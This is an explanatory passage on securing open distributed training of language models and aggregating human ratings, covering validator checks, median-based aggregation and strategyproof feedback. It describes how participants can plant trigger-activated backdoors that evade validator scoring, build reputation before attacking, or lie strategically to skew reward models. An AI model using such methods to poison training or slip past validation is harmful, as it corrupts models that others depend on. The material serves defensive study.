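Some projects train language models on computers that volunteers or paid strangers connect over the internet. Anyone may join an open project, so no one can confidently put an upper limit on ε. Early projects, such as the one that trained the ten-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1, avoided the problem by admitting only approved participants. More recent projects accept strangers, but they mainly check the work and pay for it instead of taking a median.

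Only trusted machines computed the gradients used to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). They computed these gradients from the model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems, which outside machines generated. Each outside machine also sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state, which a trusted validator could check by recomputing that state. Recomputing it is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator processes all the words at once.

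*TOPLOC* (2025) introduced the fingerprint and reports that it takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). In tests, the fingerprint detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The INTELLECT-2 validator also checks that participants did not choose easy problems or stop early to save money.

The validator can check a random sample, pay for valid work and penalise invalid work. If cheating on a batch saves a participant $1 and the validator checks one batch in ten, a penalty above $10 makes cheating unprofitable. Such a penalty deters someone who wants to be paid, but not a saboteur who is willing to lose money. The validator also checks that reported rewards lie within fixed bounds, which limits the size of a false reward but doesn't reveal that it is false. This verification works only if the validator and the machines that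 compute the gradients can be trusted.

The Templar project does accept model updates from strangers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe its scoring system, Gauntlet, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters and pay participants in cryptocurrency. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, extended the approach to 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. In each round:

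1. Participants train on their assigned text for 30 steps and upload a compressed update.
2. A validator applies some of the updates to the model, one at a time, and measures how much each reduces the error on small samples of text.
3. It gives a negative score to any update that helps more on other text than on the participant's own, which discourages copying.
4. It combines these results with a running rating of each participant and selects the best contributors.
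5. The system scales the selected updates relative to their median length, then takes a plain average.

The median here limits only the length of an update, much as norm bounding does, while the validator's test checks its direction. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. This shows that open participation can produce a competitive model, but a successful run is weaker evidence of security than a test under deliberate attack would be.

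Scoring of this kind depends on trusting the validator and its sample of text. An update can reduce the average error while planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Unless the sample includes the trigger, the score won't reveal the backdoor. Ratings also rely on past behaviour to predict future behaviour, so a patient attacker can earn a good rating before attacking. A median uses no test data or history, but it needs an honest majority, which an attacker could eliminate by registering fake identities. When registration is open, scoring updates by their usefulness may be safer.

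*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, by Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), describes another open network that pays participants by measured contribution. Each IOTA participant holds only part of the model, so its results depend on the others' work. Validators sample different routes through the network to estimate how much each participant contributes to the error.

### Training without a trusted server

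All these systems trust a server or validator. If participants exchange gradients directly, a Byzantine participant can send its gradient to some of them and not others, so honest participants may compute different medians and their models may drift apart. Exact agreement takes f + 1 rounds of messages for every training step. Approximate agreement requires less communication because honest participants only need to end up with similar vectors.

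Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, propose a method for f < n/3. It assumes a broadcast protocol that prevents a sender from giving different versions of a message to different participants. In each exchange:

1. Every participant broadcasts its current vector.
2. In each coordinate, the recipient drops up to f values from each end. The remaining ranges form a box that lies within the honest range.
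3. The recipient computes the geometric median of every possible group of n − f vectors and draws the smallest box around these medians.
4. It moves to the centre of the region where the two boxes overlap.

Each exchange at least halves the largest possible disagreement in any coordinate, so ten exchanges reduce it about a thousandfold. The accuracy guarantee is weak when the dimension d is high, because the permitted error grows with √d. The number of groups to consider is also an obstacle, since it rises from 10 with 10 participants and f = 1 to about 17 trillion with 100 participants and f = 10.

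The researchers tested the median-based method on MNIST with ten clients, one of which reversed the sign of its gradients. When the clients' data differed slightly and there was no server, the method reached 78.8% accuracy, while methods based on the mean failed to converge. With a trusted server, the median-based method exceeded 91%. With two Byzantine clients and no server, its accuracy fell to 62%. When each client held images of at most two different digits, both median-based and mean-based methods failed. The test supports using the median over the mean when no server is available, but only for a small network and one simple attack. It also suggests that a trusted server improves accuracy considerably.

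### Human judgements as inputs

Developers also train AI systems on people's ratings, and some raters may be careless, paid to lie or determined to promote a view. If three people rate each answer, one dishonest rater is a third of the panel, so the tiny fractions of dishonest participants that seem realistic for phones do not apply.

*A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) divides the task of giving AI systems good goals among components that gather data, model the world, judge how desirable its possible states are, compute rewards and act. Many copies of the reward component would each propose a reward, and a Byzantine-resilient rule would combine the proposals so that a few hacked copies could not dictate the result. Hoang warns that malicious newcomers might behave well until there were enough of them to take over, and describes much of the proposal as speculative.

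Hoang discusses judging desirability by majority judgment, a voting method that usually gives each option its median score. A difficulty is that one person's 5 may not mean the same as another's.

The median also gives people a reason to answer honestly. Suppose five people choose the strictness of a content filter, and their preferred settings are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The median is 5. The person who wants 7 can't raise it by saying 10, and would lower it by saying anything below 5. Under averaging, saying 10 would raise the result from 5.4 to 6. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest answers has the same weakness, since the same lie raises its result from 5.33 to 6.

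Collusion doesn't help either. To raise the median above 5, at least one person who wants 5 or less must give a higher answer, and that person ends up further from their preferred setting. This holds when people care only about how close the result is to the setting they prefer. A saboteur may have other aims, and then the median offers only its ordinary robustness.

The argument also fails when people care about which option wins rather than what score it gets. Suppose you rate option A at 8 and option B at 7, while two others rate A at 4 and 6 and B at 5 and 7. The medians are 6 for A and 7 for B, so B wins. If you lower your rating of B to 0, its median falls to 5 and A, which you prefer, wins.

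### Honesty in more than one dimension

For choices with several dimensions, the geometric median no longer guarantees that an honest vote gives the voter the best result. Suppose 400 people vote on two settings, with 100 at each of the points (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so that their geometric median is (0, 0). The voters close to the centre strongly resist sideways movement, so the median moves ten times as easily up and down as sideways. Now add one more person, whose ideal is (3, 3). An honest vote moves the median to about (0.004, 0.035), which is 0.027 closer to that ideal. A vote for a point almost straight up from the centre can move it 0.036 closer, a gain about 30% larger.

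*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, by El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), proves that no fixed limit on what a voter can gain by lying holds for every set of voters. With enough voters drawn from the same distribution, however, the gain has a limit that depends on how much more easily the median moves in some directions than in others. The coordinate-wise median avoids this problem if voters judge each setting separately, but not if their preference for one setting depends on another.

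Language models usually learn from comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can do arbitrarily large harm under existing methods. The paper proposes fitting a separate reward model to each rater, then combining the results with a median and a cautious choice of policy. Under assumptions about the available data, raters then gain almost nothing by lying, and the resulting policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The paper also proves that, with k raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie can do k times worse than the best policy. Part of the difficulty is that a median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so it may override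 a minority with a great deal at stake.

Paying raters for agreement is an alternative, but it may reward guessing what others will say. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies this with automated evaluators that score a language model's answers from 0 to 10. In its simulations, the median and trimmed mean tracked a reference measure of quality more closely than the average did when some evaluators were malicious. The paper also tests a reputation system that raises an evaluator's weight, up to a cap, whenever its score is within five points of the consensus. An evaluator that always scores four points too high can therefore eventually reach the same weight as an honest one.
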